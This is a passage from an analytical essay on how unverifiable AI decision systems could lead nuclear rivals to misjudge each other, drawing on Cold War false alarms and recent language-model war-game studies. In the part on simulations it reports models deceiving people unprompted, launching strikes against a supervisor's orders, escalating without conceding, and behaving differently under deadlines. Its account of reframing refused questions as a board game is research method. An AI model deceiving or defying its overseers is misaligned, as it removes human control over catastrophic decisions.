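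Dodge and Hochberg would rather use export controls, which don't need China's consent, to deny it advanced chips and the machines that make them. But they also write that computing time doesn't lend itself to inspections or ceilings, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that depends on knowing where the chips go. They report that smugglers allegedly disguised the destination of servers sold through Singapore, and that at least 11 Chinese organisations sought restricted chips through cloud services. The same evasions would weaken a treaty based on counting chips, although a treaty could let inspectors into Chinese data centres, which export controls can't do.

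## How can an unverified algorithm lead rivals to misjudge each other?

A government that can't check a rival's software, and can only partly check its own, must still act on its beliefs about both. Miscalculation is a harmful decision based on a false belief about a rival's intentions, capabilities or actions. An unverified decision system could cause it in at least four ways: the system could raise a false alarm that nobody can check in time, it could cause an accident that looks deliberate, a state could misjudge how good its rival's software is, or two rivals' systems could trigger each other's responses faster than people can intervene.

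No war is known to have started in any of these ways because of machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect the risk of nuclear war. Most of the evidence comes from failures of older computers, from theory and from analogies.

### A false alarm that nobody can check in time

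Warning software can report an attack when a sensor picks up something harmless or a computer fails. Officers have a few minutes to judge the report and can't tell from the output whether it is right, so a leader has to decide whether to respond to an attack that may not exist.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. The software detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without one it raises a false alarm with probability 1 in 1,000. A million such days would bring about 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that an alarm means an attack is therefore

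$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.001} \approx 0.09$$

Because attacks are so rare, even if a system is right on 99.9 per cent of days, about 91 per cent of its alarms are false.

The leader also has to know the false-alarm rate. If testers can say only that it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a day, the probability that an alarm means a real attack could be anywhere from about 50 per cent down to 1 per cent.

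Whether that range matters depends on what the leader might do. Let $B$ be the loss that acting avoids if the attack is real, and $C$ the cost of acting on a false alarm. If the chance of an attack is $p$, acting saves $pB$ on average and costs $(1-p)C$, so it is worthwhile only when

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

With $B = 7$ and $C = 3$, the threshold is 30 per cent, which falls inside the range. The leader should act if the software is at the good end and wait if it is at the bad end, but doesn't know which end it is at. The better choice switches from acting to waiting when the false-alarm rate rises above about 1 in 4,300 a day. To show by experience alone that the rate was lower than that, a military would have to run the system for more than 35 years without a false alarm.

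The daily chance of an attack is just as uncertain, and it changes in a crisis. If leaders think it has risen to 1 in 100, an alarm now means a 91 per cent chance that an attack is real, up from 9 per cent, even though the software has not changed.

Adding a quick, independent sensor is the best way to break this chain. Suppose a second sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. If it also reports an attack, the chance of an attack rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent, and if it reports nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. The second sensor also helps when the first system's false-alarm rate is unknown. Across the whole range of possible rates, the chance of an attack is at least 49 per cent if the sensors agree and at most 1 per cent if they don't, so the leader is clearly on one side of the 30 per cent threshold.

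This works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms would also fool the second, the probability of a real attack when both report one is only 47 per cent. Two recognisers built on the same model, or trained on the same simulated attacks, might share far more than a tenth of their errors.

### What ended the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

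On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Test software simulating an attack had somehow fed into the live displays. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. NORAD needed eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, or six according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

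A president would have had about that long to decide. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, once took a call at three in the morning reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from calling the president when his assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive dates this call to the 1979 alarm, though the date is disputed.

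Staff checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Fairly calm relations with Moscow also helped by making people sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon 200. In less than two minutes, the command told bomber crews to start their engines. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that the command's count later reached 2,020, while a Pentagon screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed. The alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

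Officers at every command post had realised within minutes that the data were wrong, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). They could tell because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Investigators blamed a faulty chip in a device that formatted NORAD's messages. The chip was replacing some of the zeros in the missile counts with 2s. Engineers changed the program to catch a repeat, but it failed to do so on 6 June, and the crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

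The Soviet case depended much more on one man's judgement. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later said he distrusted the new system and expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. By his own account, he became sure only when nothing had landed about 23 minutes later. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack of five missiles.

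Hart and Goldwater also report that in the 18 months to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about signals that might have been a threat to North America. They escalated to a more senior conference four times, or once every 137 days. As a rough estimate, at that false-alarm rate and with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each day, an alarm that reached the senior conference would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of being a real attack.

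Two of the four had physical causes that repairing a computer would not have removed. One was a falling rocket body. The other was a Soviet training launch in March 1980, when the possible path of one missile covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the conference ended after five minutes, once trackers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

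Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980 because people had corrected the computers' errors. The record supports this conclusion, at least for calm periods. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive discusses, argues that officials might have gone further if tensions had been high or the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Brown told Carter privately that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. In 1985 the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that NORAD had addressed some of the problems but that false reports continued.

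Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that a modern AI system combining all the warning data in 1979 would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would. This assumes the AI received only the simulated data. With direct access to the radars as well, it could have found the contradiction that the staff found. The system's design matters more here than the software's intelligence, because officers need a way to see the sensor readings before any program combines them.

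In 1980, a broken chip reported nonsense, such as missiles that had landed without anyone noticing, which was one clue that the alarm was false. An AI could also remove that clue, because a neural network trained on simulated attacks may make more plausible errors, such as reporting a realistic number of missiles on realistic paths.

### An accident that looks deliberate

Suppose a state's patrol drone crosses a rival's border and fires on a radar station because its target-recognition software has misidentified the station. The drone's owner calls the attack a malfunction. The rival can't inspect the drone to check, and a government that had ordered the attack to test the rival's defences would give the same explanation. If the rival decides that the attack was deliberate, it may hit back or prepare for a larger one, and the owner, knowing it ordered no attack, will see the response as unprovoked.

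When a drone's owner blames an attack on a malfunction, the explanation carries no information if honest and dishonest owners are equally likely to give it. A rival that thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate should still think so after hearing it. The rival would learn more if the owner grounded every drone of that type for a month. If an honest owner would do this nine times in ten and a dishonest one only one time in ten, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 3 per cent. Grounding the drones is informative because it deprives the owner of weapons it may need, and for the same reason an honest owner may refuse to do it in the middle of a crisis.

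Horowitz points out that it is especially hard to signal that a software accident was an accident, partly because outsiders can't observe how much autonomy a system has. The owner may not know what happened either. A neural network's errors are easier to reproduce than a faulty chip's, and engineers can usually do it if they have saved the exact inputs, the weights and any random choices. But reproducing an error doesn't explain it or show that nobody trained the network to make it. Even to reproduce the error for a rival, the owner would have to reveal the weights or the sensor data.

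After the 1979 alarm, Washington assured Moscow that US forces were under reliable control before it could explain what had gone wrong. Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive, American officials took almost three weeks to answer. They called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, considered the reply insulting. The following March, NORAD's commander still wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the alarm. The exchange was not a misreading of intent, since Brezhnev was complaining about carelessness, not accusing Carter of planning a war.

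Rivals have also shown restraint after worse accidents. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons and have fought several wars against each other. India took two days to announce that a technical malfunction had caused the launch, and an Indian inquiry later blamed three officers for not following procedures. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. Restraint was easier because the missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and because there was no crisis at the time.

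A rival may reject even a specific explanation for a mistaken strike. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington could identify the wrong address and explain how planners had arrived at it, but Beijing publicly rejected the account. If a neural network caused a similar error, a government might have no specific mistake to identify.

States can prevent an accident from leading a rival to misjudge them by keeping sealed records beforehand and by making a sacrifice afterwards, such as grounding a fleet. The rival can also wait before responding, unless a single accident has damaged it so badly that waiting would be dangerous.

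### Misjudging how good a rival's software is

Wars are expensive, so two governments that agree about who would win should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason governments sometimes fail to find one is that each has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

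Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting would cost them $c_A$ and $c_B$. A expects $p - c_A$ from a war, so it will accept any share above that. B expects $1 - p - c_B$, so it will let A have anything up to $p + c_B$. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share, $x$, satisfies

$$p - c_A \le x \le p + c_B$$

If A has an even chance of winning and war would cost each side 0.1, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 will do. Now suppose A has new targeting software and believes that its chance of winning is 75 per cent. B thinks the software is mostly advertising and still puts A's chance at 50 per cent. A will accept no less than 0.65, and B will offer no more than 0.6. More generally, no peaceful division satisfies both sides once A's optimism exceeds B's estimate by more than the two costs of war together:

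$$p_A - p_B > c_A + c_B$$

A can't convince B of what its software can do just by describing it, because B knows A would gain from exaggerating. A can test a new missile while B watches, but a convincing demonstration of targeting software would also teach B how to hide from it, so A would lose the advantage it was trying to prove.

States get some evidence about rivals' military AI from the wars those rivals fight. China can see that US forces using Maven struck thousands of targets in Iran, but the number of strikes doesn't show how many targets the software identified correctly, or how well it would work against Chinese jamming and decoys. China might therefore overestimate or underestimate Maven.

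The most dangerous errors would concern nuclear forces that are meant to survive an attack, such as missiles on trucks or submarines. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and a rival's AI can find and destroy each one with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 90 per cent, the rival has a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20. If it is 99 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent. The first country can't test the rival's software to find out which figure is closer to the truth. If it assumes the worst, it may decide to launch on the first warning of an attack, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

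Horowitz gives good reasons to doubt that AI will make such attacks easy. The attacker has to locate each truck, pass on the location and hit the truck before it moves, and do this for every truck at about the same time. Finding submarines would also require advances in batteries, communications and sensors. But a government that already fears a first strike may give these arguments less weight than the chance that its rival has secretly solved the problem.

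A state can also misjudge its own software. CSET describes a government that discovers, when war looks imminent, that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. The government no longer knows whether important forces will work or survive, and may escalate deliberately while it thinks it still can. A convincing trace of an intrusion might be enough to cause this, even if the enemy disabled nothing.

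To prevent such misjudgments, states need ways to show some of what their software can do without showing how to defeat it. They can also avoid claims that a rival might believe too readily. For example, a vendor's boast that its software can find every launcher could do harm even if it is false.

### Systems that set each other off

Two states' systems can escalate a crisis even if neither makes a large mistake. One state's software detects something unusual and moves launchers or turns on radars as a precaution. The other's software classifies these moves as preparations for an attack and takes its own precautions. The first system treats that response as confirmation of a threat and goes a step further. The cycle repeats until the two states are much closer to war than either intended.

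A simple model shows when this gets out of hand. Suppose A's system answers each change in B's alert level with a change $k_A$ times as large, and B's system answers A's with one $k_B$ times as large. After $n$ exchanges, an initial disturbance $d$ has become

$$d\,(k_A k_B)^n$$

If both numbers are 1.2, ten exchanges make the disturbance about 38 times as large. If B's is 0.7 instead, the disturbance shrinks to less than a fifth of its original size. At one exchange a day, leaders have ten days to notice and call each other, but at one every 30 seconds, they have five minutes.

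Testing each system alone would not reveal the danger. A state could measure its own $k$ and find that it was 1.2, which might seem prudent, but whether the exchange grows depends on the product of both sides' $k$ values, and the state can't examine its rival's software. Either side can still stop the growth alone by reacting weakly enough to bring the product below 1. If its rival's $k$ is 1.2, its own would have to be below about 0.83, which would leave it somewhat less prepared if the threat turned out to be real.

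Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, in the Flash Crash, when US share indices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. According to the two US agencies that investigated, a fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

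The fund's program was doing what its users had set it to do, and economists still disagree about how much its order mattered. A British trader later admitted to placing deceptive orders in the same market. A military program would be vulnerable to similar deception, since an enemy or a third country could deliberately feed it false signals.

The comparison with trading programs fits cyberattacks, jamming, air defence and drone swarms much better than it fits nuclear missiles. Trading programs were free to buy and sell by themselves, while the nuclear powers have mostly said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. Prices can also change in milliseconds, but a ship or a tank column takes hours to move. In other ways the military case is worse. The exchange could stop all its customers at once, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but nobody has the authority to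 pause two rival armies, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

Even when people run the procedures, alerts can escalate. In a June 1980 memo published by the National Security Archive, Brown explains that US bombers had to go on higher alert after any missile warning, however unlikely it was to be real. Starting an engine has almost no downside, so under the formula for acting, if $C$ is 0.01 and $B$ is 7, it is worth doing at any chance of attack above about 0.14 per cent. But Soviet intelligence might have noticed the engines. When reporters asked whether one side's alert could set off the other's, an American official replied only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

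On 3 June 1980, an officer at the Pentagon called the senior conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The rules for that conference required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. The plane took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed in the air for several hours.

Mishra, Pandey and colleagues warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) that autonomous weapons will cut the time between detection and firing from minutes to seconds, leaving people less time to intervene. Horowitz adds that governments might respond to faster conventional war by letting local commanders use nuclear weapons, or by planning to launch on warning. Either response could shift the danger from drones to nuclear forces, even if no AI helped control those forces.

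### Could AI make miscalculation less likely?

Better sensing could prevent some of these errors. If AI reduced false alarms from 1 in 100 days to 1 in 1,000, a warning centre would have about one every three years instead of three or four a year. Horowitz suggests that recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to think, and Lin suggests that AI could help resolve conflicting signals more quickly. Both benefits are plausible, because warning officers have always had to distinguish missiles from natural heat sources that resemble them. The improvement is real, even if nobody can measure it exactly, but it can become dangerous if leaders trust the system more than the improvement justifies.

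Leaders may also discount unproven systems. Horowitz expects people to trust new technology too much, then too little, before their expectations match its performance. He argues that armed forces have strong reasons to keep unreliable AI away from nuclear decisions, because they want weapons that work and dislike giving up control. The American Civil War supports his argument, since Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that were ready for use. But the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models weakens it, at least outside nuclear forces. Distrust can also lead to miscalculation if a leader ignores a sound warning. In his 1980 memo, Brown worried that repeated false alarms would cause people to ignore a real one.

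Uncertainty may make states more careful, since a government that doesn't know whether its targeting software will work has good reason not to start a war that depends on it. But the same government may be much less patient when it receives a warning and thinks it could lose its forces by waiting. Horowitz therefore expects AI's effect to depend mainly on how confident each state is that it could retaliate after being attacked.

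With $B = 7$ and $C = 3$, a leader had to know the false-alarm rate to decide whether the probability of a real attack was above or below the 30 per cent threshold for acting. If most of the country's forces would survive an attack, acting immediately saves much less. If $B$ falls to 1, for example, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The whole range from 1 to 50 per cent lies below that, so the leader can wait without knowing how reliable the software is. Lin makes the related point that a country without missiles in fixed silos would have less reason to launch on a warning that might be false, though he doesn't say whether the United States should give them up.

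States that doubt their forces would survive have the opposite incentive. Horowitz names North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that might find automation more tempting. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it developed a system called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker.

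## What do war games and simulated crises show about the risk?

Researchers study how software affects nuclear crises by simulating them. In a traditional war game, people play the governments. In many recent experiments, researchers ask language models what a government should do, or have the models play against each other.

Most of these experiments measure how readily a model escalates, and a few also measure how much its answers vary between runs. Researchers know much less about how people misread machines, although most of the ways unverified software can lead to misjudgement depend on what people believe about it.

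### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions to each of eight language models five times, for about 380,000 answers. Two international relations scholars wrote the scenarios behind the questions. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis, and the model recommends one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike.

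The models recommended a nuclear strike in under 2 per cent of their answers to these escalation questions and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

Many answers changed when the researchers repeated the question. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

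A few test runs without a nuclear recommendation don't show that a model will rarely make one, even on the question tested. If a model recommends a nuclear threat or strike in 20 per cent of its runs on a question, a tester who asks five times has a 33 per cent chance of seeing only milder answers. The tester would need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one nuclear recommendation. Five milder answers out of five rule out only rates above 45 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

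Running the models with less randomness would probably have made their answers more consistent, but not necessarily milder. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear strikes most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The experiment has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be. The fixed list of options may also make models look more decisive than they are. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, models that chose it mostly proposed combining options or attaching conditions.

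### How much depends on the wording?

Averaged across the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share significantly for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

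Language can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a board game in which two countries compete for a resource. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory with no retaliation. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model chooses a move for the tenth. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

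When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In the same winning position, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and every run in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

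Touchent also told Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English. The prompt was already in English, but this instruction raised the launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 per cent. A programmer could easily add such a line to a military system without thinking that it needed a new test. (Even zero launches in 30 runs leaves room for a true rate of almost 10 per cent.)

Results for the same model can also differ widely between experiments. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, but recommended a nuclear strike in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The researchers used different settings, and Touchent's game removes retaliation, the main reason not to launch. Neither number measures GPT-5.2's general tendency to use nuclear weapons, which a single number may not be able to describe.

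### Payne's simulated crises

Simulations with repeated turns can show how a crisis develops, which a single question can't. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They chose simultaneously from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The models played 21 games with a total of 329 turns.

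At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Three games ended in full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The 95 per cent is a share of games, and a game contains about 31 choices on average. If each choice had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a tactical strike or worse, about 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The models therefore chose such strikes less often per turn than the headline number suggests. But a government in a long crisis might also consult its software dozens of times, and one bad recommendation at the wrong moment could escalate the crisis.

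Payne's most useful finding for verification is that GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was so restrained without one that it lost all four of its matches against other models, but when there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

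GPT-5.2 seemed cautious in games without deadlines, and watching a hundred more such games might not have changed that impression. Its opponents also misjudged it from its past behaviour. In the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. A state could similarly misjudge a rival's system by relying on how it behaved in peacetime. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a summary from Payne's university, the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines suggests that evaluating a model in a single scenario may not be enough.

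Payne also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the opponent had to judge whether the attack was deliberate.

Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make matters worse, and that Payne counts them in his totals for the models' behaviour. The complaint is fair because, although Payne clearly reports how the two wars happened, he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the highest level, which it never chose.

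The scoring also rewards aggression. The side that picks the more extreme action gains territory, and enough territory wins the game. The outcome counts as mutual destruction only if both sides choose full nuclear war on the same turn. A model may therefore escalate simply because escalation helps it win under these rules.

### What the earlier experiments found

In 2025 Xu and colleagues published the results of 14,400 simulations with 12 models, in which an agent could complete its task only by doing something catastrophic. Fujimoto and Benz report that models deceived people without being told to, and sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. The simulations can show whether such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers built the conflict into every case.

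Two studies from 2024 tested models that have since been replaced, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. In one, Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary nations through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that nuclear strikes were rare.

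In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. They also failed to imitate differences between people, since describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices. The later studies by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues had no human participants, so this one is still better evidence of how models differ from experts.

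Later work supports Rivera and colleagues' finding that escalation is hard to predict, but it also suggests that the claim that language models escalate is too broad. GPT-5.2 was passive in some of Payne's games, and Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, which used real countries instead of invented ones and shuffled the order of the options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends Rivera and colleagues' method to legal and moral risks. No one seems to have published a rerun of any of these crises with models released since mid-2026, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to the newest models.

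### What happens when people play?

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which describes a war game with human players. The players represented governments in a future East Asian crisis in which autonomous weapons were in wide use. They changed how much freedom they gave their systems to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

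Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They also suggested that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. They called the work exploratory, and one game can't show how often escalation would happen. The autonomous systems were hypothetical, so their behaviour depended on the assumptions of the people running the game.

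Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a game that comes closer to measuring misjudgement. Schneider, who directs war gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution and co-wrote both 2024 studies, put players on the brink of nuclear war and gave them a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system. Although players were told that the scope and duration of the weapon's effects were unclear, they routinely overestimated the weapon, which made a first strike on the enemy's nuclear arsenal more likely. This effect was strongest among players who knew little about nuclear strategy.

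The weapon wasn't AI, but the players had a strong motive to believe in it because they had no other option. Leaders in that position might also put too much faith in unproven targeting software. The game tested how players judged their own weapon, though, not a rival's.

| Study | What it measures | What changed the results | Resemblance to systems in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Escalation, and variation between runs | The country advised, and sometimes added sentences | General-purpose models answering one multiple-choice question |
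| Touchent | Willingness to launch | Language, and an instruction about reasoning | General-purpose models playing a board game |
| Payne | Escalation, and models misreading each other | Scenarios with deadlines | General-purpose models acting as national leaders |
| Xu and colleagues | Catastrophic acts and deception | Choice of model | General-purpose agents in situations built to tempt them |
| Rivera and colleagues | Escalation and its unpredictability | Choice of model | Models since replaced |
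| Lamparth and colleagues | Differences between models and experts | Details of the scenario, and choice of model | Models since replaced |
| Wong and colleagues | How people handle autonomous weapons | Unknown from one game | Imagined future weapons |
| Schneider's cyber game | People's overconfidence in their own weapon | Players' knowledge of nuclear strategy | An imagined cyber weapon |

Maven's language models belong to the same broad family as those in the recent experiments, and one of them was a version of Claude. But a fielded system has its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say it may behave differently from the models they tested and needs its own evaluation. A model is much more likely to draft options for officials than to decide on a launch, and in that role the frequent nuclear threats in the experiments are more worrying than the rare strikes.

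### Do these experiments tell us anything about war?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who work with war games, think much of the commentary on Payne's results misunderstands what such games are for. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that games exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data only about language models. Payne partly agrees. He calls his subject "machine psychology" and says such simulations would be useful for studying human strategy only if researchers first established where models do and don't reason as people do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes a similarly limited case for using models to test theories of conflict alongside history and experiments on people.

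Panda and Reddie also find the escalation unsurprising, because models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. This explanation is plausible, though nobody outside the AI companies can check it against the training data. If it is right, a military model trained on the same writing might well have the same bias toward escalation.

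Payne expected the objection that his fictional states, which he based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union, had led the models to act out the Cold War. He replied that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the three behaved very differently given the same material. This shows that the setting didn't fully determine how the models behaved, but it could still have made all three more aggressive.

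The models may also have treated the crises as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Touchent argues that this format matches current practice because researchers already test models in war games. But the launch rates then show how models play a game, including models that refused the direct question. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* reports a related worry that models may not understand stakes as people do. It also reports that Payne does not claim to have proved current systems dangerous.

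Payne says that his 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings. Jensen and colleagues have far more answers, but those on escalation come from only 76 scenarios by two writers, and repeating the scenarios can't make up for having so few.

These criticisms seriously weaken any prediction about how a real war would go. They matter much less for the finding that a model's advice can change with the language it reasons in, or when someone repeats the question, because that inconsistency is a property of the software whether or not lives are at stake.

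### Has it happened in the real world?

No unverified learning algorithm is publicly known to have caused a crisis between states. The closest cases all differ from that scenario in important ways. The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 came from conventional computers, and officers found the errors within minutes. The Patriot batteries that shot down aircraft in 2003 killed allied airmen, so there was no rival to misread the accident. At Minab, the war had already begun, and people supplied the wrong label. The report of a Kargu-2 drone hunting soldiers in Libya remains disputed and concerns a civil war.

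This record is somewhat reassuring, since several militaries have now used such software in combat, but it is short. Project Maven began about nine years ago. By the same reasoning as for a test without failures, nine years without a crisis rule out only a rate higher than about one every three years. Even that conclusion assumes that every such crisis would become public and that the early years, when few people used the software, are a good guide to the present.

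## What can rivals do while verification is out of reach?

States that can't verify each other's decision systems can still make misjudgements less likely. Diplomats call many of the available steps confidence-building measures, which make a state's conduct clearer or less alarming to others without limiting its forces. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several when they trusted each other very little, and some worked.

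### A line for reporting incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua announced the same two steps for China in *Urgent* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would disclose, as InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

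A channel like this is meant to stop an accident from looking like an attack. The hotline between Washington and Moscow served a similar purpose in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War. US carriers in the Mediterranean sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet commanders could have taken this for the start of an American intervention. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were going to investigate.

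A state can report an accident before its rival notices anything. Such a report is more informative than a later explanation, which is weak evidence if a guilty government would give the same one. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a drone strike was deliberate. If honest owners report first in 60 per cent of accidents, and attackers pretending to have had an accident do so 10 per cent of the time, an early report cuts that chance to 4 per cent. But if no early report comes, the chance rises to 36 per cent.

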